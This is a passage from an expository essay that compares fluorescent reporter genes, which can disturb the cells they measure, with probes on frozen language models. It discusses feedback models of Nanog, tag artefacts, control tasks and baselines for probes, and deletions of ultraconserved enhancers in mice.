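and the second copy has the same equation with n₂ in the last term. The constant c_b is a baseline rate of production, c_f the most that feedback can add, and c_d the rate of decay. K is the total concentration at which feedback reaches half its maximum, and H sets how sharply it switches on. Adding the two equations gives

dn/dt = 2c_b + 2c_f n^H/(K^H + n^H) − c_d n.

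Two changes of unit simplify this. Measure n in units of 2c_f/c_d, the level that feedback at full strength would sustain without the baseline, and measure time in units of 1/c_d, writing it as τ. Then

dn/dτ = α + n^H/(γ^H + n^H) − n,

where α = c_b/c_f and γ = c_d K/(2c_f).

In the knock-in line only one copy makes Nanog, so both factors of 2 disappear from the equation for the total. The natural unit of concentration is now c_f/c_d. The rescaled equation looks the same and α keeps its value, but γ doubles to c_d K/c_f, because it is the ratio of the unchanged feedback threshold K to the level that feedback can sustain, which has halved.

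A numerical example shows what doubling γ can do. With H = 2, the levels at which production balances decay are the solutions of

n³ − (1 + α)n² + γ²n − αγ² = 0.

When α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, there is one real solution, n ≈ 0.99, and every cell settles there. Raising γ to 0.5 gives three solutions, at about 0.07, 0.25 and 0.73. The state at 0.25 is unstable, so a cell just below it falls to 0.07 and a cell just above it rises to 0.73. Random variation can therefore split genetically identical cells into a low group and a high group. A change in the number or stability of steady states is called a bifurcation, and in this example installing the reporter causes one.

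The values for the two lines are in different units, so 0.73 and 0.99 are not directly comparable. In the wild-type unit, the knock-in line's two stable levels are about 0.03 and 0.37, so even cells in its high group have well under half the Nanog of a wild-type cell.

The outcome depends on where the wild-type cell starts. For α = 0.05, two stable states exist only when γ is between about 0.44 and 0.55. The table gives the stable levels for several starting points, all in the wild-type unit.

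| γ in the wild type | Nanog in the wild type | γ in the knock-in line | Nanog in the knock-in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.03 or 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 or 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The simple expectation that the knock-in reporter line has half as much Nanog as the wild type is roughly right when the wild-type γ is 0.15. At 0.30, the reporter line loses almost all its Nanog. At 0.50, the wild type has two groups of cells, but the reporter line has only one.

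Smith and colleagues compared a wild-type stem cell line with a knock-in reporter line of the same genetic background. They stained Nanog protein with an antibody in both, so the comparison did not rely on GFP. They grew the cells in a standard medium containing serum and LIF, a signalling protein that keeps stem cells from specialising. A statistical model with two subpopulations best described Nanog levels in the reporter line, while one population was enough for the wild type. In a second medium, with added inhibitors that hold the cells in a more uniform state, the two lines had similar, compact distributions and neither showed two groups. The model with parameters α and γ can account for this, because changing the medium can alter both parameters and move the cells out of the range where doubling γ matters.

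The glow was also an unreliable guide to Nanog levels in individual cells. In the serum medium, 23% of cells in the top fifth for Nanog were GFP-low, and 11% of those in the bottom fifth were GFP-high. In the medium with inhibitors, GFP-low cells were about equally common at every level of Nanog. Such mismatches are not in themselves evidence of back-action, since two gene copies that are expressed independently would produce them even if losing a copy had no other effect.

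The antibody comparison supports the feedback model but does not prove it. Smith and colleagues did not measure α or γ in their cells, and two overlapping bell curves may fit a broad distribution better than one even if the cells do not have two stable states. The lines also differed in culture history, since the researchers had transferred the wild-type cells to fresh dishes 11 times and the reporter cells 20 times. Nanog varied considerably in wild-type cells grown in serum, and an antibody study from 2005 had already found pluripotent cells with no detectable Nanog. The knock-in probably exaggerated a variation that exists in unmodified cells.

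Other reporter designs disturb the feedback less than a knock-in, which would double γ. If the reporter sits next to an intact *Nanog* sequence and slows that copy's transcription to a fraction ε of normal, γ rises by a factor of 2/(1 + ε). In a fusion, the tagged Nanog may also keep only a fraction δ of its effect on the feedback, and the factor is then 2/(1 + εδ). In a cell with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, εδ would have to fall below about 0.15 to create a second stable state, which means the tagged copy would have to lose more than about 85% of its contribution. With γ = 0.42, a loss of 7% would be enough.

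A mild reporter can therefore change one cell's behaviour qualitatively while a crude one leaves another's intact. To predict which will happen, a biologist would need the constants of the feedback loop, which the reporter is usually meant to help find. For genes with positive feedback, Smith and colleagues rate knock-ins as the riskiest design and bacterial artificial chromosomes as the safest. They also rate putting reporters on both gene copies as riskier than putting one on a single copy.

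### Load from extra binding sites

Even a bacterial artificial chromosome can disturb the cell, because it adds an extra *Nanog* promoter. Regulatory proteins bound to this promoter are not free to act elsewhere. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

Let X be the concentration of free regulator and p the concentration of added sites. Let k be the dissociation constant, the value of X at which regulators occupy half the sites. If binding is fast compared with everything else, the amount of bound regulator is

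C = pX/(X + k).

Suppose the cell makes the regulator at a rate P, and that free molecules decay at a rate δX (with δ now a decay constant) while bound ones are protected. Binding moves molecules between the free and bound pools without changing the total, so X + C changes at the rate P − δX. Each small rise in X also raises C by pk/(X + k)² times as much. Therefore

(1 + pk/(X + k)²) · dX/dt = P − δX.

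The bracket is the factor by which the added sites slow the regulator down. With p = 4 and k = X = 1, it is 1 + 4/4 = 2. The free regulator then responds at half its normal speed because, in effect, half of every increase fills the new sites.

The steady level of free regulator is P/δ, with or without the sites. Comparing average levels in cells with and without the reporter would therefore show no difference, and only measurements over time would reveal the delay. This holds only if bound molecules are protected from decay. If they decay as fast as free ones, the total stays the same and the steady level of free regulator falls.

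Engineers who study circuits of genes call this kind of loading retroactivity. Domitilla Del Vecchio, Alexander Ninfa and Eduardo Sontag analysed it in 2008 and wrote the slowdown as a fractional loss of speed:

R = 1/(1 + (k/p)(1 + X/k)²).

With p = 4 and k = X = 1, R is 1/2, which matches the calculation above. In general, 1 − R is the reciprocal of the slowing factor, so the two formulas are equivalent.

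The size of this slowdown depends on the number of sites and the size of the cell. The term pk/(X + k)² cannot exceed p/k. One site in a nucleus of 500 cubic micrometres is a concentration of about 0.003 nanomolar. If k is 1 nanomolar, that site slows the regulator by at most 0.3%, so a few extra promoters in a stem cell should be harmless in this respect. In a bacterium, which has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, a hundred plasmids (small rings of DNA) with one site each would amount to about 166 nanomolar. With k and X both at 10 nanomolar, the regulator would respond about five times more slowly.

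### How often tags cause trouble

Clp, MreB and Nanog became well-known examples because their reporters were misleading, so they are weak evidence of how common such problems are. Projects that tag hundreds of proteins provide better evidence.

In *CyanoTag*, Perrin, Dowson and colleagues (2025) attached the fluorescent protein mNeonGreen to proteins of the photosynthetic bacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* by modifying each gene at its own place in the genome. They chose 400 proteins and obtained fully tagged lines for 330. Most proteins with a known location appeared where the researchers expected.

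That count probably makes tags look slightly safer than they are. *Synechococcus* carries several copies of its chromosome, and 16 further lines never converted all of them to the tagged version, possibly because the tag damaged an essential protein. If so, the 330 successes leave out some of the proteins that tags harm most.

Two of the exceptions among the successful lines, CcmP and CcmL, belong to the shell of the carboxysome, the compartment where the bacterium fixes carbon. They should appear as distinct spots, but their glow was diffuse when every copy was tagged. Earlier researchers who tagged only some of the CcmP copies did see spots. Perrin and colleagues suggest that bulky tags interfere with the assembly of the shell, which is a tightly packed lattice, particularly when no untagged copies are available.

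A tagged protein can also be in the right place but in the wrong amount. Perrin and colleagues compared four tagged lines with the wild type by mass spectrometry, which measures proteins without relying on their fluorescence. The tagged proteins were about 50% less abundant than their natural versions, although the genes still had their own regulatory DNA. For two proteins that normally form a complex, tagging either one also reduced the amount of the other. One uncharacterised protein, which resembles protein-cutting enzymes, was more than 60 times as abundant in the tagged lines, so the bacteria may have been destroying the tagged proteins.

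Four lines are too few to show what is typical. Perrin and colleagues cite a much broader yeast survey in which tagging significantly reduced the abundance of about 16% of proteins. In *Synechococcus*, the brightness of the tagged lines still broadly followed published measurements of protein abundance. A biologist could therefore use brightness to judge which of two proteins is more plentiful, but should be cautious about using it to estimate absolute amounts.

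### Controls and what they miss

UMass Chan Medical School's *Fluorescent Protein Tags* (2026), a guide for microscope users, recommends several controls for a fusion protein, each of which catches only some faults. Biologists can put the tag at either end of the protein, try fluorescent proteins from unrelated organisms, stain the natural protein with antibodies, and confirm that the tagged protein still works. The guide also recommends natural levels of expression, because an overproduced protein may clump or overflow into the wrong compartment.

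The usual test of function is complementation, in which biologists remove the natural gene and see whether the tagged one can replace it. In *EYFP fusions to HD-Zip IV transcription factors enhance their stability*, Subedi and Schrick (2022) describe a fusion to GL2, a protein that controls the growth of leaf hairs in the plant *Arabidopsis*. GL2 with a yellow fluorescent tag restored the hairs in plants without a working *GL2* gene, and it went to the nucleus as it should. But it broke down much more slowly than GL2 with the small FLAG tag. When the researchers blocked the production of new protein, the FLAG version fell by half in about 6.5 hours, while the fluorescent version remained stable for the full 24.

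About 10% of the plants with the fluorescent version also had leaves that curled downwards, while none of the 37 with the FLAG version did. This difference alone is weak evidence that the tag caused the curling, because 10% is only about four plants. If the choice of tag made no difference, all four would still fall in the fluorescent group about 7% of the time. Curled leaves also contained more of the fluorescent fusion than flat leaves did, which strengthens the evidence. Subedi and Schrick suspect that the fusion's extra stability let it build up, and that this caused the curling.

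A functional test can also be too easy. In *Comparison of endogenously expressed fluorescent protein fusions behaviour for protein quality control*, Schneider, Wollman and colleagues (2021) compared untagged yeast with four strains that had different fluorescent tags on Hsp104, a yeast protein that takes apart clumps of damaged protein. All grew equally well at normal temperature. Yeast with no Hsp104 at all grew just as well, so growth at that temperature could not have revealed a tag that impaired Hsp104.

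Heat was a better test, because yeast without Hsp104 died after half an hour at 50 °C, following a milder warm-up. The strain with the red tag mScarlet-I survived as well as untagged yeast, but the three strains with green tags recovered less well. The share of fluorescence that came from the nucleus also varied by tag, from about 7% with mScarlet-I to 12% with a form of GFP designed not to pair up.

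Schneider and colleagues found that an hour after a gentler heat stress, almost all the mScarlet-I cells were free of visible clumps, compared with 30–40% of cells in the other strains. They used the glow of the tagged Hsp104 to see the clumps, so they had no untagged strain for comparison. mScarlet-I also takes about half an hour to start glowing after the cell has made it. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what the microscope could detect, although the better survival of the mScarlet-I strain suggests that at least part of it is real.

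Retagging a protein with a different colour can expose an artefact, as it did for the bacterial foci. But two tags can also give different images even when the protein is in the same places. In *Fluorescence Intensity of Protein Tags Is Dependent on Their Subcellular Location*, Chen, Eichorst and colleagues (2026) put green (EGFP) and red (mCherry) versions of the enzyme PI4K2A into the same human cells. The enzyme sits on the outer surface of several internal compartments, so the two images should have matched almost perfectly, but their average correlation was only 0.81.

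Chen and colleagues then found that essentially all of the small vesicles they examined moving through the cell carried both versions, in about the proportions in which the cell made them. This suggests the cell was sending both to the same places, and that at least one of the tags was brighter in some places than in others. Other results also point to differences in brightness. Replacing EGFP with a cyan tag, mTurquoise, raised the correlation to 0.96. So did making holes in the cell's outer membrane and washing out the fluid around the compartments. For two other proteins, Rab5 and Rab7, the green and red images agreed almost completely from the start.

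Chen and colleagues think that conditions close to a membrane may dim some tags more than others, perhaps because of local differences in charge or crowding. If so, the image would be wrong even though the tag had not moved the enzyme. Comparing two tags cannot by itself distinguish this error from a real change in location.

A FLAG tag is much smaller than a fluorescent protein, at about 1 kilodalton compared with about 28, but it does not glow, so biologists have to fix the cells and stain the tag with antibodies. Dann, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CurT/CURT1 proteins are involved in cell and chloroplast division coordination*, chose this method for FtsZ and SepF, two proteins that help *Synechococcus* divide. Earlier researchers had found that fluorescent tags on these proteins disrupted division and made the bacteria grow into long filaments.

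In another photosynthetic bacterium, *Synechocystis*, Dann and colleagues did use fluorescent tags on FtsZ and SepF, and both proteins gathered at the division site as expected. When they deleted the gene *curT*, SepF formed clumps elsewhere and the FtsZ ring was tilted or misplaced. In *Synechococcus* without *curT*, FLAG-tagged versions of both proteins also formed misplaced clumps. The disturbance appeared with two kinds of tag in two species, so the tags alone are unlikely to have caused it.

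Antibody snapshots can't show whether a reporter changes how a protein fluctuates over time. Smith and colleagues propose a control that works in living cells, using a second gene that responds to the gene of interest but doesn't influence it. Biologists would build one cell line with reporters of different colours on both genes, and another with a reporter on the second gene only. If the second gene behaves differently in the two lines, the reporter on the first gene has probably disturbed the first gene. The method requires a known gene that responds without feeding back, and a harmless reporter for it.

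## What a probe on a frozen model can get wrong

A probe on a frozen model has no back-action. While the model processes an input, software copies the activation vector for the probe to read, and the model continues from the original. The model's answer is therefore exactly what it would have been without the probe. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, take a probe's score and the model's own answer from the same run in this way.

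A reporter gene shares the cell's DNA, regulatory proteins and ribosomes (the machines that build proteins), so it can affect the cell it measures. A probe can change a model only if developers use the probe's score to train it.

Because probes do not disturb the model or each other, researchers can fit one at every layer and report the best accuracy, which can be high by chance. Suppose that none of 40 layers contains any information about a yes-or-no property, and that a researcher tests each probe on 100 examples. The accuracies will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If they vary independently, the best of the 40 will average about 61%. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring accuracy on another removes this error, but other errors need their own controls.

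### Probes that memorise

A probe trained to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations could do well by memorising one tag per word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb, which requires recognising the word but not its role in the sentence. The probe would then have learned the link between word and tag from its training labels, using the model's activations only to identify the word.

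Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. The researcher draws one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and relabels the whole text accordingly, so that every "walk" gets the same arbitrary tag. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

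selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The study found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. Multilayer probes did better on a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which. Changing their design could make them more selective on this task but slightly less accurate. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, often did not help.

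High selectivity is good evidence that a probe has done more than memorise, but low selectivity is ambiguous. Suppose 90% of the words in a text carry their most common tag. A probe that stores one tag per word will score 90% on the real task and 100% on the control task, at least for words it has seen, so its selectivity is −10 points. A second probe that reads grammar perfectly but can also memorise will score 100% on both, so its selectivity is zero. Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks on similar grounds. A control task gives "love" the same tag every time, even though it can be a noun or a verb in real text, and this makes the task unnaturally easy for a probe that memorises.

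*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its method prompts the language model to do the tagging itself. This reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone.

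In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that directly penalises memorising. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. With 16 equally likely tags, a table of random tags for 10,000 words takes 10,000 × log₂16 = 40,000 bits. A probe that uses a regular difference between nouns and verbs can take far fewer.

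A control task must also let the probe take the same shortcut as the real task. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to track 12 properties during the training of two language models. Some were properties of word pairs, such as how often one word follows another. For those, they gave each pair a random label, because a probe could memorise pairs as well as single words.

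A probe can also use position as a shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising how far along a state is. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between the labels and the activations. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

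### Probes that read the format

Random labels cannot expose a probe that reads a real property of the input, but not the one it is named after. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, give a clear example. They wanted to know whether the language model Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for three kinds of reasoning, and took 250 questions of each kind from a different benchmark:

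- Deduction, from LogiQA 2.0, which has logic questions about a passage and four possible answers.
- Induction, from ARC-Challenge, which has science questions and four possible answers.
- Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, from αNLI, which has two observations and two possible explanations.

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe classified held-out questions by kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But it could have been recognising the benchmark each question came from. The number of options alone identifies every abductive question, and when Sahoo and colleagues left those questions out, a probe still separated the other two kinds almost perfectly. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy on shuffled labels should be about 33%, so the probe's selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, would still be a high 67 points.

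Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict each activation vector from its source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, and they concluded that format accounts for the entire separation.

That conclusion is too strong, because each benchmark in this design corresponds to exactly one kind of reasoning. Each activation vector can be written as h = μ + e, where μ is the average for its benchmark and e is the rest. The regression removes μ, or nearly all of it, so the remainder averages about zero in all three groups. A linear probe fitted by cross-entropy to equally large groups with equal averages does best with zero weights, which means guessing. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if Qwen had a perfect internal marker for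 deduction, because the regression would have removed the marker too. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence of distinct reasoning states, but it leaves open whether such states exist.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind. The closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But with several hundred responses, a nine-point gap is about five standard errors and unlikely to be luck. The gap may still come from format, since they measured closeness using the model's own activations.

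A better design would vary format and reasoning separately. Researchers could use several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning, fitting the probe on some and testing it on the others. Or they could write questions of every kind in the same format.

### Structure in untrained networks

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

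The 2025 paper does something similar with a copy of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Many of the correlations were nominally significant. They also fitted a probe, which predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations and the probe's success probably have different causes. Testing pure noise 600 times at the usual 5% threshold yields about 30 significant results, most of which a standard correction for multiple testing would remove. The probe's success is more likely to be real, because random layers preserve a lot of information about the words in a sentence, and words like "awful" predict a bad review. But that success isn't evidence that the network has learned about sentiment.

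The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones of the same design. Let T be the probe's accuracy on the trained network and T₁, …, T_B its accuracies on B networks with random weights. Then

p = (1 + the number of random networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. If four of the 100 match or beat the trained network, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05.

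The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors with which the model first represents each token) and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. By the final layers, this had fallen to about 0.38 with random layers and risen slightly with trained ones. The trained layers therefore helped the probe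 somewhat, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

A network that fails this test may still contain the information, since random networks contain it too. The test measures how much training added, and the result depends on what the researchers randomise. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as an alternative that takes less compute, but this would not work for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match. Its accuracy then stays the same and p is always 1. The rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it mixes them together.

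### What a failed probe leaves open

Controls protect against reading too much into a successful probe. A failed one is also easy to misread. Suppose that a and b are independent and each is 1 or −1, that the activations are h = (a, b), and that the property of interest is whether a and b are equal. Both coordinates average zero whether the property holds or not, so a linear probe fitted by cross-entropy gives them zero weight and guesses. But a feed-forward module could compute

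max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b),

which is 2 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ. This takes two ordinary artificial neurons, so the network's next step could easily use a property that the linear probe missed entirely.

A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear probe misses, but more expressive probes are also better at memorising. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. They advise particular caution when a linear probe fails and a more complex one succeeds.

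The information may also be somewhere other than where the probe is applied. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts that assign a word to one key, such as KEY1 = [apple], and another word to a second key, with filler text after each. The prompt then asks for the first word. They probed the activations at the last token, where the model has to answer, on trials in which Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong word from a set of about 50 candidates. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe at layer 18 identified the right word in 8.3% of these trials, against about 2% by chance, while a probe at the final layer identified it in 73.9%.

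The network computes the final vector from the layer-18 vectors at all tokens, so by the data processing inequality the information must have been somewhere at layer 18. The probe's failure does not show whether the information was at an earlier token and attention later moved it to the last one, or was already at the last token in a form that a linear probe could not decode.

A probe's training examples can also be too narrow. Ding and Zhang tested a probe for causal direction on a family of questions that they had left out of its training, together with a closely related family. The probe was right on only 2 of 24 questions, although the model answered all 24 correctly, so the model must have had information that the probe missed.

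### Right answers that the model does not give

Karim and colleagues' final-layer result is striking because the probe found the right word on trials where the model named a wrong one. Karim and colleagues had filled the gaps with text that repeated the competing word 12 times, to provoke such errors. They trained each probe on half of 800 trials and tested it on the rest. The 73.9% was the best of four settings:

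| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Final-layer probe's accuracy on wrong-word trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, asked for the first | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys, asked for the first | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| One key reassigned, asked for its first value | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key reassigned, asked for its first value | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues do not report a control task. This matters less than usual because the right word varies at random from trial to trial, so a probe could reach 74% on new trials only if the activations carried information about that word.

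It is less clear that the model had identified the right word. In the two-key task, that word and its competitor were the main candidates in the prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading which words had occurred and discounting the one repeated in the filler. Asking for the second key on half the trials would help settle this, because the probe would then also need information about which key the question asked for.

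The probe also had an advantage over the model because it had been fitted to hundreds of labelled examples of this exact task. A language model chooses its next word with a linear readout of the same final vector (after rescaling it), which gives each word a score called a logit. In these trials, the probe picked the right word where the model's own linear readout did not. Suppose the final vector marks the first key's word with strength 3 and the repeated word with strength 5, along different directions. If the model's readout responds equally to both marks, it will choose the repeated word, but a probe can learn to ignore the second mark.

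In that example the information affects the output by raising the right word's logit from 0 to 3, but not enough for the model to choose that word. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. In another run of the 256-token task, where accuracy was again about 20%, the right word's logit was on average only 1.02 below that of its strongest rival. A gap of that size makes the right word about 36% as probable as the rival. Karim and colleagues define used information as the mutual information between the right word and the word the model chooses. That definition ignores any effect on the probabilities of the other words, so information that is unused by their definition may still be used in the sense that changing it would change the output.

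Karim and colleagues also eliminated nearly all the errors by restating the keys' values every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 trials right without the restatements and 399 right with them. The model can evidently do the task when the evidence is close to the question. But the restatements add new copies of the answer, so this result does not show what happened to the original copy.

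Ding and Zhang found a similar gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy on questions about cause and effect. They used 80 questions from the CLadder benchmark in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang also fitted a linear probe to each model and chose its layer, using only questions whose answers agree with common sense. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model. Its accuracy was 30 to 36 points higher than that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

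The paper acknowledges that the probe's label was partly confounded with the format of the question. To check this, it uses six families of questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation, including some with misleading causal words. In Qwen-14B, one of the larger models, the probe was right on every question, which is good evidence that it was not just reacting to causal words. But Qwen-14B's own yes-or-no answers were also all correct, so this test did not reproduce the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

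The probe's success also depended on wording. When Ding and Zhang fitted it to one phrasing and tested it on another, it averaged 67.2% accuracy. On a second benchmark, it reached 84–91% at layer 24 but only 51–61% at layer 16.

An experiment that needs no probe gives better evidence that the models had the information. Ding and Zhang kept the body of each prompt but replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice between two arrows, one from the first event to the second and one in the opposite direction. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 26.3% of the yes-or-no questions and 98.8% of the arrow choices, so its wrong yes-or-no answers were poor evidence that it could not work out the causal direction.

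Both experiments show that a model's activations can contain information that its answer does not express, but not that the model never uses that information. The information may shift the probabilities of words the model does not choose, as the logits in Karim and colleagues' task suggest, or it may matter only when the question takes another form. A probe's weights cannot show whether the model uses the information either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features a probe weights most are not necessarily those the model relies on.

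## Reporter activity tested by deleting DNA

To learn whether a system uses a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see what happens. When the signal comes from an enhancer, biologists can delete the enhancer.

### Moving a piece of DNA and removing it

A reporter assay tests whether a piece of DNA can activate transcription in an artificial setting, and a deletion tests whether removing that piece from its natural place affects the gene or the animal. Neither result implies the other. Some sequences that activate a reporter come from parts of the genome that regulatory proteins cannot reach. Thomas and Buecker suggest that the cell may have silenced them during development. Deleting such a sequence should change nothing. Deleting an active enhancer may also change nothing if a second enhancer does the same job.

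### Four deletions and four healthy lines of mice

Ultraconserved elements are 481 stretches of at least 200 DNA letters that are identical in humans, mice and rats. They seemed to be good candidates for DNA that an animal needs. Most do not code for protein, and many of these lie near genes that control how an embryo develops. *Perfect and imperfect views of ultraconserved sequences* (Snetkova, Pennacchio and colleagues, 2022) reports that biologists had tested 245 of the non-coding elements in mouse embryos, and that 123 reliably switched on a reporter.

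Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, chose four elements whose loss seemed likely to do harm. All four had driven a reporter in mouse embryos, and all were near genes that cause marked defects when inactivated or when their expression is altered. The longest, at 731 letters, is next to *Arx*, a gene needed for brain development. Male mice without *Arx* die shortly after birth.

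All four lines of mice without these elements were viable and fertile, with litters of normal size. Ahituv and colleagues also compared them with littermates that still had the elements:

| Test | Mice from each deletion line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to 25 weeks | 8 males and 8 females | No deaths |
| Blood chemistry, 16 measurements | At least 6 males and 6 females | A few small differences |
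| Examination of tissues at 6 weeks | 2 males and 2 females | One mouse with a single kidney |
| Activity of nearby genes | 4 embryos | Less *Sox3* in the forebrain of one line |

The exceptions were hard to interpret. Each of the four lines had 16 blood measurements, so about three of the 64 comparisons should reach p < 0.05 by chance. A second measurement of *Sox3* showed a 20% drop, which was far from significant. When Ahituv and colleagues examined about a hundred mice with the same deletion as the one-kidneyed mouse, they found one more with a single kidney, and none among 30 littermates. If 2% of such littermates also had one kidney, a sample of 30 would contain no cases about 55% of the time. But the deleted element lies near *Wt1*, whose loss causes kidney defects, so the deletion could still cause a missing kidney in rare cases.

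Diane Dickel, a genomicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, later told Scientific American that "those mice should have been dead" (*"Dark Matter" DNA Influences Brain Development*). The experiment shows that an element can be active in a reporter assay and almost unchanged over tens of millions of years without being necessary for survival in a laboratory.

It is much weaker evidence that the elements do nothing. Even with no deaths among 16 mice, the true death rate could be as high as 17%. Examining four mice leaves about a 41% chance of missing a defect that affects one animal in five. It could also miss a moderate change in every animal, such as a shortage of one type of neuron, unless someone counted the cells.

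Natural selection can act on differences far smaller than these tests could detect. Suppose each copy of a deletion reduces the number of offspring by 1%. After 500 generations, the ratio of deleted to intact copies would fall to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its starting value. If mouse litters average eight pups with a standard deviation of 2.5, a biologist would need roughly 15,000 litters from each line to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% reduction in litter size.

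Ahituv and colleagues suggested that the deletions might do harm outside the laboratory or over many generations. They also proposed that other regulatory DNA had compensated for the missing elements.

### A closer look near *Arx*

In *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development* (2018), Dickel, Ypsilanti and colleagues tested both explanations on four ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx*. In reporter embryos, the enhancers hs119 and hs121 are active in overlapping areas of the lower forebrain, and hs122 and hs123 in similar areas of the upper forebrain. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete each enhancer alone, and then both enhancers in each pair.

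The mice again lived and bred. This time, however, the researchers examined their brains in detail and found neurological or growth abnormalities in nearly all the lines. Snetkova and colleagues summarise the effects:

| Deleted enhancers | Effect |
|---|---|
| hs119 | Lower body mass |
| hs121 | Altered densities of some neuron types |
| hs122 | Less *Arx* expression in the upper forebrain, and an abnormal hippocampus |
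| hs123 | None reported |
| hs119 and hs121 | Both sets of effects, generally more severe |
| hs122 and hs123 | About as severe as losing hs122 alone |

Elnitski and Ovcharenko (2018) report in *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* that body mass was up to 15% lower in some lines, and that one of the brain changes was a 62% loss of cholinergic neurons, which signal with acetylcholine. Deleting a pair of enhancers significantly reduced *Arx* expression in the embryonic forebrain. Expression of other genes within a window of 10 million DNA letters hardly changed, which suggests that the enhancers acted through *Arx*.

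The mice of 2007 probably seemed healthy partly because the tests were too insensitive. If redundancy (the presence of a backup) were the whole explanation, single deletions near *Arx* should have been harmless, but three of the four had effects. Redundancy does seem to play some part, since losing hs119 and hs121 together was worse than losing either alone.

Elnitski and Ovcharenko's title is fair if "dispensable" means that an animal develops normally without the enhancer. If it means that the animal can survive and breed in a laboratory, the 2018 experiments confirmed the earlier result. Snetkova and colleagues count eight ultraconserved enhancers that biologists have deleted individually in mice. All the mice were viable and fertile, but four of the eight lines had abnormalities. No one had published a direct test of whether those abnormalities would be a disadvantage in the wild.

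The reporter patterns were also a poor guide to the effects of deletion. Deleting hs119, which is active in the forebrain, made mice lighter but caused no obvious brain defect. Another ultraconserved enhancer, hs280, is active in the limbs, and mice without it were small but had no gross limb malformations.

### Backup enhancers and sensitised mice

Redundancy is clearer in limbs, where a missing or extra bone is easy to see. In *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development* (2018), Osterwalder, Barozzi and colleagues deleted ten limb enhancers one at a time. Each enhancer had driven a reporter in embryonic limbs and lay near a gene whose loss deforms limbs. They examined the skeletons of three to seven embryos from each deletion line and found no change in the number, shape, length or position of the bones.

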